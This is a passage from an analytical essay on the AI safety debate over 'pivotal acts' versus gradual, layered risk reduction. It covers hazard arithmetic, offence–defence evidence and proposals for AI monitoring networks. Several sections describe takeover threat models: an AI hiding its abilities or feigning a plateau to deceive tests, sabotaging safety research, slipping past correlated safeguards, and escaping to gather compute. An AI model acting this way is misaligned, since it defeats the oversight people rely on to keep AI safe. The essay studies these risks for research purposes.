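Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, and Rob Bensinger argued about the second claim in 2022 on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Kulveit wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act". He thought it artificially divides the range of possible actions into those that save the world and those that don't count. He also thought it encourages people to look for heroic deeds, which he said is mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safe. In his view, the term replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder to solve.

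Kulveit's main example is a nuclear power plant. Engineers make it safe by intervening at many points where something could go wrong, not with one strong intervention. They also add layers of defence so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. Kulveit accepted that heroism can work. An armed team that stormed the control room at Chernobyl and shut down the reactor would have prevented the disaster. But he claimed that most of the safety comes from these many measures, and that the same is true of AI.

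If six layers of defense each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, all six fail together only one time in a million. Eubanks has a similar example with backups. Each hard drive has an even chance of failing in a given year, but the owner replaces failed drives and adds one more copy every year. Adding that one copy is enough to give the data a 29% chance of lasting forever. But any constant yearly chance of an accident that destroys all the copies at once brings the long-run chance back to zero. A misaligned AI, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around its safety systems, and whatever got it through one layer could get it through the others as well. Kulveit's analogy is therefore much stronger for accidents and ordinary misuse than for an AI working against its overseers.

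Kulveit also challenged his readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Bensinger thought this a very weak argument. He replied that AGI is new, and that what happens with it will depend on how computers work and how engineers behave, not on how often heroes appeared in the past. He found the remark about complex systems too general for the same reason, since a rule of thumb can't be used to identify its own exceptions. Both replies seem right. For nearly all of those three billion years, nobody existed who could have acted deliberately, so we can't learn much about deliberate acts from the record. But the replies show only that AGI may be an exception, not that it is one.

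Bensinger claimed that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a very good future without major deliberate actions or events. Kulveit found this highly implausible if it meant that no smooth path exists, but plausible if it meant that smooth paths exist and humanity won't take one without serious effort. He expected some of the effort to come from ordinary incentives, since developers will want aligned systems if those perform better. He claimed that such forces could become strong enough without any event that people recognize as important when it happens, but he didn't claim that they would.

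Bensinger's sentence combines "deliberate" with "event", but tens of thousands of engineers could deliberately spend thirty years making AI safer without ever producing an event. If the sentence requires only deliberate effort, Kulveit can mostly agree with it, and it doesn't establish the second claim.

In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit explains the wider disagreement by contrasting a true step, where a quantity jumps from one value to another, with a slope so steep that it looks like a step from a distance. On a slope there are always systems in between, such as an AI that has begun to deceive people but is still bad at it. Developers who test regularly for deception could catch such a system, learn from it and slow down. With a true step they would get no warning. Kulveit stresses that continuity doesn't make the world safe, because humans could align each individual system almost perfectly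 and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

Commenters asked Kulveit whether the difference matters in practice. One imagined an AI that goes from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. That change would technically be continuous, but nobody would have time to act. Kulveit answered that developers with good oversight could still stop the training partway. The commenter thought a year or two was more realistic, but expected people to waste that time because competition would prevent a pause. They thought thirty years would be very different. Another commenter concluded that the important question is whether change comes faster than people can effectively respond. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Continuity assumptions* added that progress already comes in separate steps, such as from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so the question is how big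 the steps are.

This suggests that the second claim should be about whether risk has to fall faster than ordinary institutions can reduce it, rather than whether the decline is literally continuous. The answer depends heavily on the starting hazard. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody learning to build one, unless a pivotal act or process finishes first. Suppose this means a hazard of 50% a year. Even if the hazard halved every year, which would be extraordinary progress, humanity would have only a 29% chance of surviving. Something would have to work very quickly, or before the AGI existed. If the hazard starts at 10% a year, reducing it by a fifth each year gives about the same chance of survival as leaving it at 10% until an event ends it after five years.

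Bensinger denied that he simply has a taste for sudden change. He pointed out that humans did not evolve special abilities for physics, chemistry or biology, and use the same general abilities for all three. He argued that an AI that acquired those abilities could therefore advance in many fields at once, and that a sudden danger calls for a fast response. Kulveit suspected that intuitions about continuity come first and guide the search for arguments. Both may be partly right, but only Bensinger's argument about general abilities can be checked against how AI develops.

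By the end of their exchange on the Alignment Forum, Kulveit guessed there was perhaps a 2–5% chance that a planned pivotal act is the solution. Bensinger gave about the same odds that, if the future is saved, it is saved by a pivotal process spread over many institutions.

### How anyone could tell that the decline was fast enough

No one could record a catastrophe that ends humanity, so the obvious evidence about the risk is that none has happened. Years without a catastrophe are good evidence that the risk has been low, but nearly useless for showing that it will keep falling. The chance of ten quiet years is about 63% under the fading path that starts at 10%, and 35% under a constant hazard of 10%. A quiet decade should therefore raise the odds of the fading path over that constant hazard by a factor of less than two. Under a constant hazard of 2%, the chance of a quiet decade is 82%,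 which is higher than on the fading path, even though the constant hazard eventually kills everyone.

The selection effect raised in the discussion of Thorstad also applies here. People who have survived a dangerous period tend to conclude that it was not so dangerous, and they are often right. But their judgments are a biased sample, because it excludes those who underestimated the danger and died.

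Better evidence would come from the parts that make up the hazard:

- how many actors can build or run a dangerous system, and how fast their number is growing
- how often such systems do something seriously harmful in tests or in use
- what share of those attempts the safeguards stop
- whether the safeguards fail independently or all at once

If the numbers for the middle two fell over several generations of models, that would be a reason to think the danger was fading, especially if the number of actors had stopped growing. Each generation would have to be more capable than the last, because a safeguard that works on weak systems may fail on strong ones. One of Kulveit's commenters suggested that a misaligned AI might also pretend to have stopped improving at about the human level until it was strong enough not to need the pretence. The tests would then show a reassuring trend while the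 danger was rising.

It also matters how long each safeguard lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model Thorstad used by adding more realistic patterns of risk and varying how long an intervention's effects last. For AI, this duration depends on institutions. If a new government can abolish a testing agency after four years, the risk reduction it provides should not count as permanent.

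A defender of pivotal acts could answer that an event is easier to check. People would know whether dangerous projects had stopped, while they might argue forever about how fast the risk was falling. This is probably the best practical argument for wanting an event, but it shows only that one would be useful, not that one is necessary. An event can also mislead people into thinking the danger has ended, when their survival still depends on the hazard that remains. Suppose that after five years at 10% a year, a dramatic intervention cuts the hazard to 1% a year instead of to almost nothing. The chance of surviving the whole century is then about 23%, far below the 60% of the uneventful fade.

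### Whether a slow decline can count as decisive

If a defender accepts all this but counts any decline fast enough to keep humanity alive as decisive, the reply to the critics becomes the truism that a danger lasts until something ends it. No example of gradual progress could refute that, because any progress that worked would count as decisive. Kulveit could agree and keep working on layered defences, since the truism gives nobody a reason to plan a pivotal act.

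The weakened reply is still somewhat useful for testing plans. It rules out any plan that makes each year a little safer but never brings the yearly risk below a substantial level, and any plan that delays the danger without a stated purpose for the delay. This was the LessWrong complaint about many AI safety plans, and Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies. He objected to the assumption that many small changes generally don't add up. The arithmetic supports him in principle, since small changes add up if each one lasts and the next ones come quickly enough.

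To return to the second claim, a defender has to make a prediction that could turn out false. They might predict that the hazard will reach 30% a year within three years of the first AGI, and that no combination of laws, safety research and commercial incentives will halve it in less than ten years. If both predictions were right, gradual measures would almost certainly fail. Kulveit could challenge either one, by arguing that early systems will be too weak to pose that much risk or that governments move faster when frightened.

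## Whether safe AI could hold off dangerous AI built later

Some people who reject pivotal acts would let other AI projects carry on and try to make the world hard for a dangerous AI to harm. They would rely mostly on aligned AI, which could, for example, secure computers, detect new diseases early and watch for AI systems that have escaped human control. If this succeeded, careful developers could protect everyone from careless ones without shutting them down. Barten lists this as one of his three ways out, but thinks it probably won't work.

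The bet is about the offence–defence balance, which is how much it costs to cause harm compared with preventing it.

### Many acts instead of one

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because many uses of aligned AI can together reduce the risk even if none of them is pivotal. Aligned AI can speed up alignment research and help demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. It can also consume the "free energy" (roughly, the easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet) that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. An AI that escapes into a world of badly secured computers and untried business ideas can quickly gather money and computing power. If aligned AI systems have already secured the computers and taken the profits, an escaped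 AI will grow more slowly.

Whether safe AI could hold off dangerous AI built later depends largely on how AI develops. Yudkowsky describes an AI that can build advanced nanotechnology and overpower everyone. Christiano expects that by the time any AI can do that, earlier systems will either have killed people in more mundane ways or have radically advanced human research. Yudkowsky's scenario is more plausible if AI systems hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back.

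He also objects to the power that many pivotal acts require. A laboratory strong enough to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He admits that getting governments to impose such restrictions would be an unusual success, but thinks it much more likely than Yudkowsky thinks human survival is.

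Christiano thinks powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He says that many acts can "greatly reduce" the risk, but he doesn't say they would keep it low, and a hostile AI could keep growing even if its growth were slowed.

### A lead that later AI could not overcome

A comment on *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, apparently by the researcher Carl Shulman, makes the stronger claim that if people can trust an AI to do AI research and to run factories and security forces, it could develop the best technology possible and build industry in space from resources that nobody owns. An AI introduced later might then catch up technologically, but it could not close the gap in resources.

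The commenter applies this to particular weapons. Physical barriers, detection and sterilization could completely block engineered diseases. A very rich defender could find nearly any software flaw a poor attacker could find, and might meet even a nuclear attack with millions of interceptors. If there is a weapon that no defence can stop, such as a way to make the vacuum of space collapse (a hypothetical disaster in physics), the commenter expects the larger civilization to discover the danger first and to enforce a ban if the parties can't negotiate a treaty.

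On this view, the case for banning AI projects once somebody has built AGI rests almost entirely on failures of alignment. People who favour pivotal acts expect that nobody will be able to trust an AI with rapid self-improvement and industrial expansion for a long time, although a more limited AI might manage one decisive task. This diagnosis fits MIRI's 2017 plan for a deliberately limited AGI.

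Barten replied that an AI aligned with people would have to wait for their permission, and that most people would want to rein in something so powerful and alien. He also thought an AI might be able to take over the world even if it could not build industry in space. The commenter answered that growth on this scale could let one country safely disarm its rivals, so governments would have to reach deals they could verify or trust, or expand quickly themselves. If the deals failed, the commenter wrote, every option would look "scary and abrupt".

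That answer is a large concession, because a lead big enough to contain every later AI would probably also be big enough to subdue every other government, and Christiano objects to that kind of power. A defender with such a lead might never attack anyone, but other countries would have to rely on its restraint.

The idea is less alarming if many parties share the lead. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* argues that people can handle a world with some bad AI systems if the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI goes to systems that obey responsible actors, and if people do the work needed to shift the balance towards defence. Falling costs don't necessarily break the first condition, because it is about shares of computing power. A hobbyist in 2040 might own a dangerous AI while governments and companies own a million times as much computing power. Whether their larger share protects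 anyone depends on how much damage an AI can do with a tiny one.

### Using AI to make AI safer

These proposals assume that developers can align powerful AI in time. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how AI might help them. He describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems do research that leads to more capable AI, which then does better research. In the other, safe AI systems do work that lets people safely use more capable AI, which can then do more of the same work. This work includes alignment research, measuring how dangerous a system is, securing the outside world and helping governments verify agreements.

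Developers stay safe as long as their most capable AI remains below the level they can handle. They can raise that level quickly or hold back the AI. These aims conflict somewhat, because if developers hold the AI back for long, they lose the more capable assistants that would have helped with safety.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If developers can slow down only for a limited time, this may be the best time. Before then, their AI assistants would be weaker, and afterwards they would be working with systems able to disempower humanity. But Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is conclusive, because early restraint may make later restraint easier, and people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards dangerous AI while promising to stop at the last moment.

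If the plan worked, the result might be what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", in which very many people and AI systems make the world safe without any single dramatic action.

The plan could fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad. Power-seeking AI systems may sabotage safety research while doing other work well, which would slow safety research while capabilities research continued at full speed. Any AI able to help enough may also already be able to take over. Carlsmith considers all of these problems serious, but he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI's help now.

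Some critics doubt that the safety loop exists. One critic in an online discussion saw no reason to think that AI helps safety research as much as it helps capability research, or that there is less safety research to do. The critic expected each advance in AI to widen the gap between capability and safety, and thought a halt was by far the most plausible way to narrow it. MIRI's leaders have been at least as pessimistic. Carlsmith cites a statement from early 2024 that they thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment.

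A more optimistic participant in the same discussion imagined a company whose AI systems outperform the best human researchers and already try hard to do the right thing. If the company devoted a fifth of its AI labour to alignment, in two months it would get as much work as 10,000 top experts could do in roughly eight years. The critic objected that this assumes the problem is solved by starting with aligned AI. The optimist replied that the problem would at least have shrunk to aligning systems of roughly human ability, but put the chance that such systems would scheme against their developers by default at about 40%.

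A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that each developer has its own most capable AI and its own limit on how capable an AI it can handle safely, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its limit. Even if the safety loop works at one company, careless rivals remain a danger unless that company's AI can defend against theirs.

### What attackers can skip

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether safe AI could defend against dangerous AI built later. Defence is difficult partly because an attacker needs to exploit only one of many weak points. If an organization has 1,000 computers and each has an independent 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them will withstand it is about 37%.

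Defensive AI must also obey the law, because its owners must. A security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but would have few rights elsewhere. An AI working for the police could act only after somebody had broken the law, and only in its own country. A hostile AI could steal money, pay or blackmail people to help it, and spread to any server it could hack. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but the new powers might be dangerous, and the public would be unlikely to accept them without understanding the threat. Obeying the law also has some advantages, such as public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

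The law also limits Christiano's point about free energy, because aligned AI has to leave dishonest business opportunities to its opponents. A takeover may not require much money anyway.

The essay recommends several overlapping layers of defence, but warns that they fail if success in a single area, such as biological weapons, is enough for a takeover. Long plans are much easier to stop. If a plan has ten necessary steps and defenders have an independent 20% chance of catching each one, it succeeds only about 11% of the time, so a great deal depends on how many steps the shortest route to disaster requires. In the essay's example, a logistics AI with a hidden goal passes its safety tests and begins to copy itself, but monitoring systems detect its unusual network traffic and computing use, and people shut it down.

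For engineered disease, that route may be short. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* reports that people in biosecurity often consider the field "offense-dominant" but hope that new technology could reverse this. One opponent of pivotal acts has suggested installing skin-safe, germ-killing ultraviolet light in all public spaces and improving wastewater monitoring. No single installation would be decisive, but the same person warned that gradual preparation has to come before the first catastrophic attack, because afterwards it would be too late.

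According to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, an AI that could protect humanity indefinitely would need at least every capability a hostile AI could use to threaten it. If so, defence requires aligning an AI that could destroy humanity. This resembles Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act. The thesis is fairly convincing for an AI that has to hunt down other AI systems. It is less convincing for passive protection, since a ventilation engineer can install filters that stop a new virus without knowing how to make one.

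### The example of software flaws

Software is probably the best case for defence, because a flaw disappears once somebody fixes it. *The zero days are numbered*, an online discussion about the Firefox browser, quotes the browser's developers' hopeful claim that "the defects are finite". (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's maker has fixed it.) If defenders fixed every flaw first, a later AI could search the same program and find nothing. One participant doubted that software would be free of bugs any time soon, but agreed that AI now finds more bugs than a team of humans can, and finds them faster and more cheaply.

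After a flaw is found, somebody must write a fix that doesn't break the program, and every user must install it. Attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw, as the October test on Firefox showed. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that investigators at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found a real attack system exploiting already patched flaws without human input. A fix doesn't protect users who haven't installed it, and it may even make them easier to attack.

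Defenders then have to repeat the process for all the other software that matters. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?* estimates that fixing most flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, would cost between $31 million and $168 billion, with a mean of about $140 billion. The mean is near the top of the range because a small chance of enormous costs raises it. The author thinks even this is too low, since it leaves out human reviewers and flaws that arise when different programs interact. Governments could afford $140 billion if they thought human survival depended on it, but somebody would have to agree to pay.

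Attackers could still get past perfect software through flaws in the hardware or mistakes by its users. A comment on *The primary sources of near term cybersecurity risk* argues that people could in principle fix hardware, though more slowly, but could not fix human users. An attacker who tricks an employee into giving up a password doesn't need a flaw in the code. The same commenter observes that nobody had published a complete way around Apple's restrictions on an iPhone 14 or 15 running recent software. A rich company can evidently make one product very hard to break, but that is easier than protecting everything people own.

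### Evidence from 2026

At the start of the year, many researchers expected AI to help attackers more than defenders. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) cites several of them and argues that an AI agent can be an effective attacker without being an expert hacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* left the question open. It noted that AI was making attacks faster and larger, but that a rise in recorded attacks could partly reflect better detection. Attackers can use a tool that often fails, but the report pointed out that a hospital or power company needs reliable tools and has no standard way to check whether AI tools are reliable.

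The best evidence for defence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms that lacked access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

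That last figure reflects a rise in disclosures, not a drop in the number of flaws exploited, which did not change. If disclosures double and the number exploited stays the same, the share exploited halves. The firms did find many more flaws before attackers used them, and Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional ones. This is a real benefit, but it shows what happens when defenders get a better tool first. Their head start may be short, since open-weight models are only months behind on hacking.

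Direct contests between AI systems are less conclusive. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests in which defending agents patched 54% of the flaws, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28% of cases. The defenders' lead was no longer statistically significant when they also had to keep their services running and prevent every intrusion. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but 23 contests are too few to rule out a substantial advantage for either side.

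Other findings suggest that attackers have an advantage. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research finding that hiding new flaws inside apparent bug fixes costs about a thousandth as much as defending against such attacks, and that automated defences detect only around 62% of them. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, November 2026) describes a weekend of calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, when the specialist firms that might have helped were at capacity. This is only an anecdote, but it shows a shortage of responders that better software alone doesn't remove.

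The evidence suggests that AI has helped rich defenders who get it early, and everyone else much less. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes poorly funded organizations with old computer systems, which face stronger attackers but cannot adopt the new defences. Whole countries can be in the same position if they can't afford the best AI or another state refuses to export it. This is a serious problem for containing a hostile AI, because the AI could gather computing power from the least protected machines without attacking well-defended companies like Apple.

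This evidence is about ordinary hacking, in which victims can recover and defenders can learn from their losses. None of it involves an AI trying to take over the world. A defence that stops 99% of attacks would be excellent against ordinary criminals, but it would not be enough if any one of the remaining attacks could end humanity.

### What a successful defence would prove

If defence works, proponents of pivotal acts are wrong that someone must stop every dangerous project. But they are still right about the first claim, that something must bring the risk down and keep it down. Defence would do this if it kept pace with each new generation of AI and the yearly hazard fell fast enough.

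This defence would not have to be a distinct event, since fixes, filters and monitoring could spread over many years. One actor would not have to do it alone either, since most of these measures work better when many countries adopt them. Under Arbital's broad definition, a decisive contribution to this defence could still count as a pivotal act, even if it was giving away an excellent vaccine or a method for writing secure software.

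This is less clear for the plan that relies on an overwhelming lead. One company or country might gain that lead in a few months without asking anybody. Even if it used the lead only for defence, its rivals would have lost their independence. The commenter who proposed the plan also proposed an enforced ban as a fallback for weapons that no defence can stop, so even a well-defended world might sometimes need the power to shut a project down.

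A central disagreement is therefore how large the lead must be. One defender of pivotal acts argued that even if, five years after the first AGI, people could align one exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, they would have to use it for a pivotal act immediately or die. This would be true if attack is so much easier than defence that equal strength is not enough. If equal strength is enough, or if having most of the world's computing power can make up for a disadvantage, a broad group of countries and companies could defend themselves without any one of them being able to rule the rest.

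## Whether a pivotal process is a pivotal act under another name

Even a world with strong defences might sometimes have to shut down a dangerous project, and whoever could do that reliably would have great power over everyone else. Two months after his first criticism of pivotal acts, Critch suggested dividing that power among many institutions. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), he agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but he objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system for the whole change.

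Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure, and a worldwide network of emitters is ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. He calls this a pivotal outcome, meaning a change in the world that moves humanity onto a safe path, whoever brings it about. If one institution built the network and imposed it on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the emitters in different countries, it would be a pivotal process.

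Critch admits that the example needs much more detail, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the network would work. He claims only that a process would be safer and more practical than an act, and does not predict that humanity will manage to build the network. A process could change the world piece by piece, and it would not keep raising the alarm that some group is about to transform the world by itself. Laboratories would also not have to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders. He suggests that a chief executive might worry that such employees would slip out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against the company.

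Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act, but concludes from it that anything able to transform the world alone is too dangerous for one actor to attempt.

### What the mild description leaves out

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning chips only because Critch had left it vague. He asked how the "global dictatorship" running the emitters would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether it would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, and how anyone could be sure that it would stay friendly to its own citizens. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are.

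Most of these questions are fair. A network that can catch a rogue AI anywhere has to watch computers everywhere, and a country that stays out could shelter the system the others fear. But Yudkowsky also assumed a lot. Critch had described states and companies acting separately, and shared monitoring does not have to lead to a dictatorship, since police forces in many countries help each other catch criminals without answering to a single ruler.

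Other commenters supplied some of the missing detail. One, who had spent a career working on hardware and software systems, suspected that the emitters would in practice have to be missiles. A false alarm would then blow something up, possibly in a country that had never agreed to the plan. The same commenter suggested that people should review every alarm before anything fires, but warned that the network could also simply fail to notice a rogue AI. Another commenter thought the designers would have to choose between four kinds of detector:

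- An imprecise detector that is quick to fire would shut down computers everywhere.
- An imprecise detector that is slow to fire would probably miss a rogue AI.
- A precise detector that nobody updates would have to recognize future AI systems on which nobody had tested it.
- A precise detector that engineers keep updating would give a hostile AI a way in, through the updates or the people who write them.

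The network would have to be extremely precise. If it checked ten billion devices once a day and wrongly condemned one in a billion, it would make ten such mistakes every day.

A single builder would face these problems as much as fifty would, so they are not a reason to act alone. But they support Yudkowsky's complaint, because a phrase like "immune system" makes them easy to overlook.

A different objection in the thread seems more damaging to Critch. He holds the outcome fixed and compares two ways of reaching it, but acts and processes may not be able to reach the same outcomes. In the stock example of a pivotal act, nobody else has the hardware to build an AGI, so it is clear why that world would be safe from AGI. The commenter knew of no equally concrete outcome that a process could plausibly achieve. If there isn't one, the general advantages of processes are irrelevant. There are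 more candidates now than in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, is a draft treaty by MIRI researchers. It is specific enough to answer the complaint about vagueness, but it remains doubtful whether states would sign it.

### Whether people should still discuss acts

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes, but objected to what he saw as an attempt to make people shun the idea of pivotal acts and anyone who supports them. Suppose Critch thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. A stigma might then help slightly in the other 90% of cases, but it would leave humanity unprepared when its survival depended on an act. Bensinger wanted people to debate acts openly, assign probabilities and prepare fallback plans, so that nobody would rush into an act at the last minute.

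He also distrusted complicated plans. Each additional step or participant makes a plan harder to analyse and gives it another way to fail, and he worried that the complexity would hide the part that is supposed to save the world. Kulveit replied that the definition, as he understood it, excludes small measures, such as one with an 80% chance of getting another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously.

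Bensinger's preferred act is much less violent than burning chips. An AGI would help build whole-brain emulations, and thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before any became dangerous. One sceptic of pivotal acts found this much more reasonable, but could not see how the copies would discover every project in time. The plan needs nearly as much surveillance as Critch's network.

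I think Bensinger is right that a taboo on discussion would be a mistake.

It would not settle Critch's main worry, which is about laboratories that intend to act. A university seminar on whether coups are ever justified alarms a government less than an army planning one does, but the two are harder to tell apart when some of the people in the seminar are also army officers.

### The same network built in two ways

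Suppose that Critch's network would work, and that either one actor or many could build it.

Twenty states that each monitored their own computers would collect about as much information as one actor monitoring all of them, but no single state would have all of it. This would make the information harder to abuse, and would also make it harder to follow an AI that copied itself from one country to another.

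The network would do the same damage to a rogue AI's hardware whoever operated it. But a single builder might meet resistance almost everywhere, while a broad alliance would have to deal only with the countries that refused to join. If one of those countries could host a world-ending AI, the alliance would still have to persuade it, coerce it or live with the danger. A process may therefore need much less force against people than an act, but Critch has not shown it would need none.

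A pivotal process can differ from a pivotal act in who authorises the network, but calling something a "process" does not guarantee wider consent. Critch defines a pivotal process by the number of builders, without requiring the agreement of the people affected. If ten rich states built the network together and aimed it at 180 countries that nobody had consulted, that would be a pivotal process, but the 180 would have nearly as much reason to object as if one state had acted alone. Conversely, all the world's governments could vote to have a single agency build the network. Several of the advantages Critch attributes to a pivotal process, such as not alarming everybody, depend more on consent than on the number of builders.

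The power to veto or correct the network is probably the best reason to prefer a process. A participating state could refuse to install its part, or switch it off if the others abused it, while a single owner could ignore every complaint. But a state could also use its veto to protect its own dangerous project. Bensinger feared that "design by committee" would cause delays that doom otherwise promising projects.

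How much a committee costs depends on its voting rule. Suppose that a reviewer confirms 90% of real alarms and mistakenly confirms 10% of false ones. With three such reviewers who make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Who must confirm an alarm | Real alarms acted on | False alarms acted on |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer | 90% | 10% |
| All three reviewers | 73% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 3% |

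A majority vote does better than the single reviewer on both counts, while a rule that gives each reviewer a veto misses more than a quarter of the real dangers. Most of the benefit disappears if all three reviewers rely on the same faulty detector.

Pivotal acts and pivotal processes also differ in how other people would react beforehand. Critch argues that a laboratory known to be planning an act would frighten its rivals into racing to perform their own. A supporter added that if many AI safety researchers advocated such acts, the officials and companies whose cooperation they need would trust them less. One commenter replied that a laboratory's initial attitude hardly matters, because an aligned AGI would persuade its owners to perform an act only if that were best. The commenter expected rivals to predict this, so the plan wouldn't affect the race. But rivals have to decide how fast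 to work before the AGI exists, and they can't know that it will be aligned or that its owners will listen. An open process would probably alarm them less, though they would almost certainly notice a military alliance installing weapons that can disable foreign computers.

If the planners are wrong about the danger, a process gives them more chances to find out before they have done much harm. An act that changes the whole world at once may leave them no chance to correct the mistake. But the planners could also be wrong that a process will finish. A half-built network of emitters might protect nobody, because a rogue AI could run wherever the emitters were missing.

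Bensinger distinguishes two meanings of "safer", because a plan that is less likely to cause a disaster can still be more likely to be followed by one. His example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which he says banned COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. He is mildly sceptical that renouncing pivotal acts would make humanity safer even from the projects that renounce them, and much more sceptical that it would make humanity safer overall.

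Suppose an act has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise ends the danger. A process has a 2% chance of causing one, and if it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of failing to end the danger. If that failure always leads to catastrophe, the total risk is 20% with the act and 51% with the process. If it leads to catastrophe one time in ten, the total risk with the process falls to about 7%, well below the act's 20%. Bensinger and Critch could therefore agree on everything about the two plans and still choose differently, because they could disagree about how likely failure is to lead to catastrophe. Bensinger expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years unless something stops it.

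Some of the dispute is only about what counts as a pivotal act. A commenter imagined a forum comment that changes the discussion and, through a long chain of consequences, leads to a solution to alignment. Under Arbital's broad definition, a decisive contribution to a process can be a pivotal act, so pivotal acts and pivotal processes overlap and the charge of relabelling is partly correct. The charge is wrong if "pivotal act" means that one group imposes the outcome, because acts and processes then differ in who authorises the outcome and who can veto it.

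### A political problem in technical form

Critics also accuse defenders of pivotal acts of relabelling. One commenter in an online discussion wrote that "do not build AGIs" is a political demand because it restricts people's freedom. Either a majority agrees to the restriction and enforces it on the rest, or a minority with overwhelming power forces it on the majority. In this commenter's view, "pivotal act" is just a nice name for the second option and presents a political problem as a technological one. If the whole world agreed on an act beforehand, the agreement would be regulation, and the technology would merely enforce it.

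A commenter on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* asked what the successful team should do after destroying the chips. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and if the team could not defend itself, countries would destroy it, rebuild the factories and resume the race in a more hostile world. The team would therefore need an AI able to defeat every army on Earth. The team would probably also have to govern to keep society from collapsing.

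In *We should think about the pivotal act again* (2025), Barten, who had earlier put his hopes in regulation, similarly argues that people who did not understand why they couldn't make GPUs would rise up against the ban, so the AI would have to suppress them indefinitely. He concludes that the core of the traditional pivotal act is "social, not technical". The social problem is hard to avoid because a pivotal act must have lasting success. Destroying hardware once is not pivotal if people can replace it within a generation, or if better algorithms make the surviving hardware sufficient.

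A single project might end up governing the world without planning to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that the first project to build an aligned AGI would have to choose the rules the AGI follows. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's board the final say whenever the rules are unclear or need changing. If the AGI were much more powerful than any state, the board would then hold something close to a government's authority over everyone.

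Yudkowsky acknowledges the political problem. When asked whether the nearest government would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI, he replied that this is a "sociological problem" he does not know how to solve, although it looks much less impossible to him than alignment. He found it easier to imagine the head of Google DeepMind making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would align the AI. The questioner doubted that a small state could keep the AGI from larger ones. He or she also said that Yudkowsky's earlier explanations had not made the political side of the idea clear, and worried that nobody would work on it. The charge of disguise is therefore unfair to Yudkowsky's considered view, but it fits much of the discussion that treated "burn all GPUs" as a complete plan.

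The definition of a pivotal act does not require anyone to rule the world. Johannes C. Mayer complains in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) that many people equate the idea with using AGI to take over the world. In his counterexample, AI researchers are omniscient and there is no "Monolithic Control Structure". Such researchers would presumably know which systems not to build, so nobody would have to police them. The example fits the definition, but nobody knows how to make researchers omniscient.

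Barten's alternative is slightly more practical. An aligned superintelligence would demonstrate its power without hurting anyone, tell the public about the danger and the case for regulation, and then switch itself off, leaving humanity free to decide what to do next. This plan combines an act with a process, since one AI gives the warning but governments have to provide the lasting safety. People might ignore the warning, however, or governments might see the demonstration and want the same power for themselves.

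Replacing the lone group with governments does not remove the danger of abuse either. A commenter on Barten's earlier post, *AI regulation may be more important than AI alignment*, could not imagine an enforcement system that could block unaligned AGI indefinitely without also giving its operators the power to silence dissidents or enrich themselves. In the other online discussion, a defender of pivotal acts said that any rules strong enough to stop people from pooling home computers to train an AGI also look authoritarian. The critic who had called pivotal acts a political problem agreed and said all the options were bad.

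## Whether a treaty would end the danger or suspend it

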